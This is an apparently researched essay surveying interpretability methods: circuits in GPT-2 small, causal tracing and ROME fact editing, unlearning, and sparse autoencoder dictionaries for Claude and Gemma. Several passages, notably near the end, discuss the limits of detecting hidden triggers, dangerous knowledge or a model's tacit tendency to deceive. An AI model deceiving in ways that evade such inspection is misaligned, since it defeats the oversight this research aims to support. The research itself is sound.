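Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods were those that estimate the effects of many patches at once from the model's gradients and those that learn which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a 2025 competition on the benchmark, it helped to combine several methods and to filter out components with unstable effects. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be small too. Its method for ranking components also works well on connections between larger parts of Llama 3.1. Researchers have also used attribution graphs to trace circuits in commercial models.

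The benchmark also tests how well methods find where a model represents a given concept that matters for a task, which bears on the efficiency claim. A method trained to look for that concept did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. So when researchers already knew what they were looking for, a ready-made list of features gave them no advantage.

AI agents might eventually take over interpreting the parts, but famous circuits are a poor way to test them, because an agent that can recite most of a known circuit may not be able to find a new one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit by referring to published work, which it credits to Anthropic. The answer describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing John's score, but they mainly redirect the name movers' attention.

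### Whether separate studies add up

The task-first approach can add up to general knowledge of a model only if circuits for different tasks share components, and its defenders can point to evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues found that most of their name movers, backups and negative heads also affect predictions on repeated random tokens, where there are no indirect objects. Merullo and others later reported that GPT-2 medium uses many of the same heads for indirect objects and for a task about the colours of objects. In 2024 Krzyzanowski, Kissane and others used sparse autoencoders to help examine every head in GPT-2 small, producing the kind of catalogue that Wang and colleagues had worked without.

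If networks reuse heads like this, each study adds a few entries to a map that later studies can consult. This is the best argument that the two approaches eventually produce the same map. But reuse also makes a catalogue more valuable, because a description is more useful when it applies to twenty tasks, so reuse doesn't settle which approach should come first.

The description of induction heads was accurate, but they still had an unexpected role in the indirect-object circuit. An entry based on one task is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about what the component does in another. A map built this way also has no entry for a component unless someone has studied a task that uses it, so the map offers little support for claims that something is absent.

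Carrying results over to other models is a separate problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites earlier findings that GPT-2 small and medium share the indirect-object circuit, while Pythia models use a different one that is consistent across sizes. The paper's own similarity scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The paper suggests interpreting a small model and applying the result to larger models in the same family, for instance from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 2.8 billion. That would save work, although calculating the scores already required knowing which components belong to the circuit in each model. The results support the universality that Olah's team hoped for, but only within a family of models.

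### Many circuits for one behaviour

All of this assumes that there is one circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to check exhaustively. It distinguishes two strategies. "Where-then-what", which Wang and colleagues used, first finds a set of parts that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets them. "What-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for parts whose activations match the algorithm's steps.

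Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. At least two procedures can compute this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | Output |
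|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures always give the same output but have different intermediate steps, and Méloux and colleagues could not tell which one the network uses even by looking inside it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly when they searched for parts first, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. When they started from the two procedures instead, they found 159 ways of matching them to the network's activations. For both procedures, changing the matched activations always changed the output as the procedure predicted.

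The median number of explanations under the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Task-first researchers have the more obvious problem, since the circuit they find may be one of thousands of faithful ones. The 13-head and 26-head circuits in GPT-2 small are a mild example. But map-first researchers can't avoid the problem by describing the parts before looking at any behaviour. Even with the circuit fixed, the same neurons had hundreds of consistent descriptions, and researchers writing a catalogue have to choose one.

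There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. They come from toy networks, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, though they add that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why. Some of the 85 circuits may be real duplicates that the network uses side by side, which a completeness test like Wang's could detect. When Méloux's team trained one network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. A language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same parts, which may rule out many descriptions that fit only one task. If so, checking a head's description against many behaviours is more useful than getting another faithfulness score on the original behaviour, whether the description came from a catalogue or from a circuit.

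Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic answer of accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the model. That suits someone who wants to fix a particular fault. It suits someone who wants to know whether a model is reasoning honestly less well, because two explanations could pass every test so far and still imply different answers to that question.

### Starting from a phenomenon

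Philosophers of science have a more general argument for starting with behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* notes that the search for a mechanism, in biology as elsewhere, typically begins with a phenomenon that someone has identified and described. Behaviour remains useful after that, because edge cases and patterns of breakdown help narrow down the possible mechanisms, as the sentences with two Marys do for GPT-2 small.

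The same paper questions whether there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, and none of these is the one correct level. If networks are similar, the right parts to catalogue depend on what the catalogue is for, and they are hard to choose well before anyone has a question in mind.

The usual reply is that describing a behaviour doesn't explain how the model produces it, since many different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. This is a reason to look inside the model, but researchers can do that without cataloguing its components first. Wang and colleagues did so and found that GPT-2 small uses 26 heads to identify indirect objects, some of which push against the correct answer. Nobody could have worked that out from the task alone, because other models have simpler circuits. In *Emergence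 of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained a model with a single layer and two attention heads to perfect accuracy on a symbolic version of the task. Models trained to use few of their weights also have simpler circuits.

One argument for cataloguing components first is that researchers can't start from a phenomenon until someone has noticed it. GPT-2 small's ability to complete a sentence about Mary and John is easy to notice. But Olah's team found the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 without looking for them, because they were going through the neurons one by one.

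## Editing a stored fact, and whether knowing its location helps

One reason to want a map of what each part of a model stores is that researchers should be able to use it to find where to intervene when the model has learned something false or dangerous. Facts are a convenient test of this idea because researchers can easily check whether an edit has changed the model's answer.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, and then tried to edit them there. They started from this task rather than from a map of the model's components, a year before anyone had labelled its neurons.

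### Corrupting a sentence and restoring it piece by piece

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the model. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. In the third, they add the noise again but restore one internal state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. The effect of that state is the amount of probability that returns:

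effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. States just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, but the effect at the end of the name was a new finding. Most of it came from the MLPs (up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention).

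Meng and colleagues concluded that, at the last token of a subject's name, MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about that subject, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test this account, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single weight matrix in one MLP. ROME treats the matrix as a memory that returns a value for a given key. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, and the value is what the MLP then adds to the residual stream.

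Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first averages the neuron activations over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", which gives the key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that k\* produces v\*. If all keys have length 1, and leaving out a correction that protects directions other keys often use, the result for any key k is:

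new value for k = old value for k + (k · k\*) × (v\* − old value for k\*)

For the Space Needle, k · k\* is 1, so the new value is exactly v\*. For a subject with a perpendicular key, k · k\* is 0, so its value stays the same. A landmark with an overlap of 0.6 receives 60% of the change, so the model's answer about its location may also shift towards Paris. The side effects therefore fall mainly on subjects with similar keys.

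The researchers built CounterFact, a dataset of about 22,000 false statements, to check for this. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer for the edited subject, and the percentage in which it preferred the old answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Edited statement | Rephrased statement | Similar subjects unchanged |
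|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training on one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with limits on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but the edit did not change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the large effects. They took this match as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts and how.

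### Whether the trace predicts the best layer to edit

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They tried editing each of 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, at nine different layers. Many of the facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the layers the usual methods edit.

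For each fact and layer, they calculated the share of the lost probability that tracing restored. In their Space Needle example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring it to 0.462 would count as one half. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to edit at layers where tracing restores more of its probability.

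At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the trace and edit scores was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, the trace alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. The trace therefore added almost no information about edit scores once the layer was known.

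ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's poor score, and the other layers left little variation for the trace to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on rephrased prompts and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods, another dataset and GPT-2 XL.

They also tried changing the task, in case a fact's location matters more for erasing or strengthening it than for replacing it. In all these variants, the trace explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that imitates causal tracing but has little practical use.

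Both sets of results can be correct. Middle layers may store many facts and also be good places to edit, which would make the averages agree, even though tracing a particular fact doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute, which is close to Meng's conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. If that conjecture is right, tracing shows where training happened to put a fact, but an editor can write the replacement somewhere else. Tracing was still useful for finding the right token, since ROME works better at the end of the subject's name.

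Later work has mostly agreed about the choice of layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that found the same in more models, and proposes using the model's gradients to choose layers instead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in one model but 0.33 in the other, where editing also worked in many layers with low tracing scores. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the traced layers with editing the last three layers in a model that handles images and text. The traced layers scored 95.22 for reliability and the last three 94.77, although the gap was larger on one measure of generalisation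 (75.01 against 70.90).

Finer localisation might improve editing. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons, and reports that this does less damage to similar but unrelated facts than editors that rely on causal tracing. *SCAN* (2026) selects small components by estimating their influence on the answer, and reports near-perfect scores after 1,000 edits in a row. But a good edit is weak evidence that its location was right. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch developed a way to find the best edit at any location, and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model. This also weakens the argument that ROME's success confirmed where GPT-2 XL stores its facts.

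### Aiming at the step that looks the fact up

All these experiments mainly measure whether the model's answer changes. Someone removing dangerous knowledge also needs to know whether the old answer is still inside the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and found that it does matter which components researchers edit.

Guo and colleagues built on earlier studies that had divided factual recall into stages. When a model is asked about an athlete, some MLP layers first add the athlete's sport to the activations at the name (lookup), and later components turn this information into an answer (extraction). Guo and colleagues suspected that methods like causal tracing, which rank components by their effect on the output, tend to select extraction components. Changing those components could stop the model from giving the old answer in one format without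 removing the knowledge.

The researchers located the lookup layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by training linear probes to read off the athlete's sport and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. These probes don't work for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories. For those facts, the researchers used path patching to find the components that write the answer directly to the output, then patched again to find the MLPs that feed those components.

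The researchers then trained only the chosen components to give a new sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They used the same training method for each choice and kept the number of trainable weights equal in most comparisons. After edits to the lookup layers, the models also tended to give the new sport in multiple-choice questions, a format not used in training. Edits to the other choices, including components chosen by causal tracing, random MLPs and the whole model, did not generalise meaningfully to that format.

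They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. If an edit had only hidden the knowledge, this retraining should bring it back. The models recovered up to 63% of it after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Similarly, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits.

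This result has limits. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most choices of components did about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for the small groups of athletes, because none of the models recovered the CounterFact facts. The approach is also less distinct from causal tracing than it seems, since Meng and colleagues had already described middle MLPs as looking facts up. Guo's team selected components by their role, whereas causal tracing selects them by the size of their effect on the answer.

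### Erasing knowledge from a known place

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) knew where the facts were stored because they chose the location. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let text about each group change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The task was to make the model forget three groups and remember the other three.

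Existing unlearning methods suppressed the answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. When Boglioni and colleagues confined a simple method to the weights that stored the information, it erased the information well and resisted those attacks. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that location doesn't matter. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that only function matters, because the weights were selected at random and had no recognisable role.

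The most likely explanation is that replacing an answer and removing knowledge are different problems. An edit at any of many places in a network can override a fact, but to remove the fact, researchers have to change whatever stores it. Hase's erasure test doesn't contradict this, because it measured only how far the probability of the true answer fell. Ordinary models may also spread a fact over many weights that have other uses, so the fact may not have as clear a location as those in *LACUNA*.

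Knowledge does seem harder to remove when it shares weights and activations with other knowledge. For *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on Wikipedia. For part of the training, they let biology articles change only a small set of weights, and they varied the length of this part to separate biology from other topics to different degrees. They then applied three unlearning methods that used no information about how the models had been trained. Under two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, the least separated model lost 1.3 times as much as the most separated ones, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may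 have changed other things too. It was also originally designed to concentrate knowledge in chosen weights, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of entanglement from that of location.

### What a catalogue entry would have to say

An entry that gives only a location might place the Space Needle's city in the MLP at layer 15, based on evidence that restoring this layer brings back the answer. That would be little help in editing the fact, because changing many other layers also changes the answer.

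A catalogue would need to describe a layer's function by listing what the layer receives, what it adds and which later components use the result. Researchers could use this information to predict the effects of an edit. If the layer looks up the city, editing it should also change the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, but if the layer only puts the city into words, the model may still give the old answer in another format. The entry would also have to list the layer's other uses, since these determine what an edit will damage. The GPT-2 XL neuron labels provided much less information than this.

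This doesn't show that the catalogue has to come first. Guo's team got its description from studies of factual recall, and needed to know only what a few layers do, without explaining their neurons. Editing has also benefited from findings about how models represent knowledge in their activations. Barez and colleagues report that newer editors have used these findings to largely reduce the substantial side effects caused by ROME and its successor MEMIT.

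*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the best example here of a catalogue being useful. It introduced PISCES, a method for removing a whole concept, which searches the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder for the concept, finds the MLP weights that write those features, and reverses the features' contribution to the weights. Barez and colleagues report that PISCES brings accuracy on the concept close to chance and damages other knowledge less than the methods they compared it with. They also warn that some prompts may still bring out part of the concept.

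Edits can also make a catalogue outdated. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used a feature dictionary for the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B to study what factual edits had changed. The dictionary described the model much less well as the number of edits grew, so the researchers put only one edit in each copy of the model.

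## Feature dictionaries for large models, and whether they can be complete

PISCES and *Circuit-Diff* both worked from a feature dictionary. Anthropic has made the fullest case for building such dictionaries before doing anything else. Its case is stronger than the one for cataloguing neurons because it begins with a reason why networks need to be divided into components.

### Why Anthropic put the parts first

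A layer's activations are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the volume of such a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a layer represented only 100 properties of a text, each either present or absent, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations, and people could examine only a tiny fraction of them. But if each property means the same thing regardless of which others are present, 100 descriptions are enough to explain every combination.

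In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives this as the reason features matter so much. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote that they saw no way to understand, search or enumerate the space of activations without splitting it into independent components that people can understand one at a time. Their programme therefore began with finding the right components.

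Olah also explains why his team didn't just look for the features it cared about. Some layers of an image model detect snouts, fur and eyes, and only a later layer combines these into a dog's head. A linear probe on one of the earlier layers will still predict dogs' heads very accurately, so a researcher who expected a dog-head detector there would seem to have found one.

The largest hope for a complete set of features is that it could help show a model is safe. Olah suggests that researchers who went through the features one by one might be able to support claims such as "this model will never lie." He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

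This argument supports the absence claim well, since anyone who wants to cover every possible activation has to reduce the number of things to check. It gives much weaker support to the necessity claim. Wang's team dealt only with the activations that arise when GPT-2 small reads sentences about Mary and John, and succeeded using attention heads as the parts. The argument also assumes that the components are independent. If the meaning of one component depends on which others are active, 100 descriptions are no longer enough.

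### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder first computes how active each entry in its dictionary is, then rebuilds the activations from the active entries. For activations x and a dictionary with F entries:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

Here w_i and b_i are learned numbers that determine when entry i becomes active, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The direction d_i is what the entry adds to the reconstruction x̂, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

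loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f_1(x)‖d_1‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖) ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the entries, weighted by λ. Each f_i is multiplied by the length of d_i because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making every f_i tiny and every d_i huge.

Without the penalty, the SAE could reproduce the activations perfectly without explaining anything, by using two entries per neuron, one for its positive values and one for its negative values.

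The earlier example of three features stored in two neurons shows what the loss rewards. A text that is both French and computer code has the activations (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). With λ = 0.1, an SAE could treat it in several ways:

| Active entries | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French (1) and code (1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a separate entry for French code (1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

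The second row is correct because this network was built to store only three features. But the loss is lower with a fourth entry for the combination. A small dictionary has no room for that entry, though a large one may well include it if French code appears often enough.

The loss does not depend on what the network does with its activations. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage because the features' effects on the network's output can then serve as an independent check. They set a fairly demanding standard for a dictionary. People should be able to describe when each feature is active and what it does to later computation, the two descriptions should agree, and the features together should account for a significant part of what the layer does.

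### From one small layer to Claude and Gemma

Bricken and colleagues began with a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the smallest language model that needs a feature dictionary. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activations. The features were much easier to describe than the neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, while one feature responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences.

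To test whether the patterns come from the text rather than the model, the researchers shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. It mostly found features for single tokens, along with others that fired on contexts the researchers could make little sense of. So training had added something to the original model's activations that the text alone does not explain.

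Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. Features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

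| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Still working | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

A dead feature is one that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one but only a little over four times as many working ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features. The sample is also rather small for testing a dictionary of this size, since a feature for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead.

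Google DeepMind has instead aimed for breadth. Its Gemma Scope dictionaries covered Gemma 2, a family of small models that anyone can download. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which imitate a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs its activations. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data to produce the collection, which it believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

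Because of these releases, a university group can now study Gemma 3 using a dictionary it didn't have to pay to train. Templeton and colleagues similarly say of their own work that a dictionary only has to be trained once, and that finding the features for a given purpose then takes only a few prompts.

### Sixty per cent of London's boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, so Templeton and colleagues checked whether their largest dictionary had a feature for each borough. In tests of this kind, they gave the model a short phrase that mentioned a concept and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude described each feature, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. The researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

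To learn why some concepts have a feature and others don't, the researchers checked between 100 and 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had a feature depended on how often the word appeared in text like the SAE's training data. Elements mentioned often nearly always had a feature, and those mentioned rarely didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is about once in 12 million tokens.

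By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, or once in several thousand books' worth of text. That is about 83 times the 12 million working features in the largest dictionary. The training data would have to grow too, because an SAE can learn a rare concept only if the concept appears some minimum number of times. If the data grows in proportion to the number of features, and training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, the compute needed for a single layer rises by a factor of 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000.

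Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude. They estimated that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Claude had, and they called this untenable without far more efficient methods. They also had no estimate of how many features there are.

Feature dictionaries are bad at capturing rare concepts, which is a problem for anyone looking for a hidden trigger or knowledge of an obscure poison, since these may hardly ever come up in ordinary text. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, by contrast, is easy to get because people write about the bridge constantly. Training the SAE on more relevant text might help, though Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in Claude's, because the two were so similar. But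 choosing the text requires knowing roughly what to look for, which gives up part of the reason for building a general catalogue.

Claude may, however, have no separate feature for some of the missing boroughs. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could identify New York City with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. A dictionary containing both features would have no entry for New York City, but it wouldn't have missed anything. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model the dictionary covers. It might also overstate the coverage, because the boroughs are well documented.

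### What is left in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is a more direct sign that the dictionaries are incomplete. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The model also computes and can use the remaining variance, up to 35%, but no dictionary entry describes it.

Other measures give higher figures. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their small model's MLP activations with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from that MLP. A dictionary of 131,072 features, trained with a weaker penalty, kept 94.5%. They expected each further gain to take more and more features.

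Percentages of this kind depend on the baseline. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes a dictionary for GPT-2 XL that recovered 97.5%, even though most of its 131,072 features were dead. The 0% baseline for that figure is the model with all its activations at that layer set to zero, which ruins its predictions. With the dictionary, the model was noticeably worse but far from ruined, as its prediction loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true next token, so this increase is like a typical probability falling from 5.6% to 4.7%.

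Some of the error comes from the SAE's sparsity penalty. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with strength a along a direction of length 1. The SAE chooses the estimate f that minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is f = a − λ/2. With λ = 5, the value used for Claude, a strength of 10 is estimated as 7.5, and any strength below 2.5 is set to zero. Researchers call this shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their dictionaries, however many features they trained.

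Part of the error, however, consists of concepts that a larger dictionary would have features for. The two larger dictionaries for Claude contain a group of features about earthquakes. In the smallest dictionary, none of the nearest features seem related to earthquakes. This alone doesn't prove that earthquakes were in the error, because the small dictionary might have represented them with a combination of other features.

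Leask and others (2025) distinguished between these possibilities by inserting single features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features could only replace ones that were already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had left out. Each increase in size therefore adds new concepts and also divides old ones more finely.

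This is somewhat encouraging for anyone trying to map a network's components, since the error shrinks and some of what comes out of it makes sense. But the error may never reach zero, and what remains may be important. That remainder is the part that matters for the claim that a network lacks a worrying feature, especially if the feature would rarely be active.

### Whether there is one correct list

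The figures for San Francisco in the table show feature splitting. One feature in a small dictionary becomes two in a larger one and eleven in a still larger one, each with a narrower meaning. Bricken and colleagues saw the same in their one-layer model with base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64 and the next had three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third looked arbitrary until they noticed that it fired on strings that decoded to ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for such a feature, which makes it as good an argument for cataloguing as the high-low frequency detectors were.

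To explain feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an SAE of unlimited size would find, and that many of these features lie close together in clusters. A smaller dictionary would then summarize the set by using one feature for a whole cluster. If this is right, the choice of dictionary size doesn't matter much, and a coarse dictionary could be a sensible way to take a first look at a large model.

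Their own results already showed that features sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so the dictionaries do not form a simple tree. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

The table of losses for French code suggests a worse problem. An SAE with spare capacity can lower its loss by adding entries for common combinations of features, even if the network doesn't represent them as separate features. In the limit, an SAE could have one entry for every text in its training data, which would give a perfect reconstruction but explain nothing. So the ideal set of features can't simply be whatever an SAE of unlimited size would return.

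Leask and others tested whether the features in large dictionaries are basic units. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first SAE, and found that many of these broke down into other features. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units, which would form a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further.

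Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs of the same size on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights, and got different sets of features. The comparison with maps at different scales can't explain these differences.

Even with a fixed dictionary, methods can disagree about which features are present. In one part of the Google DeepMind update, Lewis Smith kept the directions that an SAE had learned but replaced its encoder, which decides which directions are active, with an algorithm that searches for the best combination for each input. This generally recovered more of the model's performance for the same number of active features. For one feature he examined closely, the two methods agreed well when the feature was strongly active but hardly at all when it was weakly active.

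A better reconstruction is not necessarily the right one, because a powerful algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot read. Bricken and colleagues avoided algorithms more powerful than an SAE for this reason. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer, so the network can probably detect what the encoder detects. The precaution is sensible, but the choice of features then depends partly on a guess about what the network can do.

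Feature absorption, which Barez and colleagues list among the known failures of SAEs, does more damage to individual labels. Suppose that the model represents Hackney with a direction for London plus a perpendicular direction for what is particular to Hackney, each with strength 1. The penalty is 2 if the SAE uses an entry for each direction, but √2, or about 1.41, if it uses a single entry that points between them, and the single entry reconstructs the activations just as well. The SAE therefore tends to include the London part in the Hackney entry, and the London feature does not activate when the text mentions Hackney. The feature is still labeled "London", and the label looks right on nearly every example anyone would check, but someone who relied on the feature to detect London would miss Hackney without any warning.

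### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith made a broader objection in a 2024 essay that gave his own views, not his team's. He separated two claims that people tend to treat as one. The weaker claim, which he thought the evidence supported well, is that networks represent many things as directions. The stronger is that everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions. If each direction also has a single meaning that people can understand on its own, then a large enough list of features would describe the network completely. This is the strong feature hypothesis, and Smith argued that much of the work on SAEs assumed it without anyone quite defending it.

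His simplest counterexample is a counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. The counter is a legitimate part of the program, but it does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network contained something similar, researchers who label features by looking at the texts that activate them would never work out what it was. They would have to understand the procedure first, which reverses the order in which map-first researchers want to work.

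Smith also uses the example of a chess program. We might expect it to represent the board, and perhaps the pieces. It's less clear that it must also represent the rule for how knights move. If it did, another part would have to apply that rule, and we could ask whether that part needs a represented rule too. Eventually, some part must move knights correctly without consulting a represented rule. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge tacit.

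If a model's tendency to deceive were like the knight's move, it would come from how the model's parts work together, and no part would represent deception. A researcher could read every label in a complete dictionary without finding the tendency, and the model would still deceive in the right circumstances. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the absence claim, more serious than the computing that a billion features would require, because no amount of computing would remove it.

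The example doesn't show that real models are like this. Researchers have found directions for many abstract concepts, including several kinds of dishonesty, and it would be odd if a model that often talks about deception had no representation of it. But representing deception is different from being disposed to deceive, as Templeton and colleagues warned when discussing the features for lying that they found in Claude. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident. He still thought SAEs were useful for exploring a model, but not for finding its true variables.

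### What defenders of dictionaries can say

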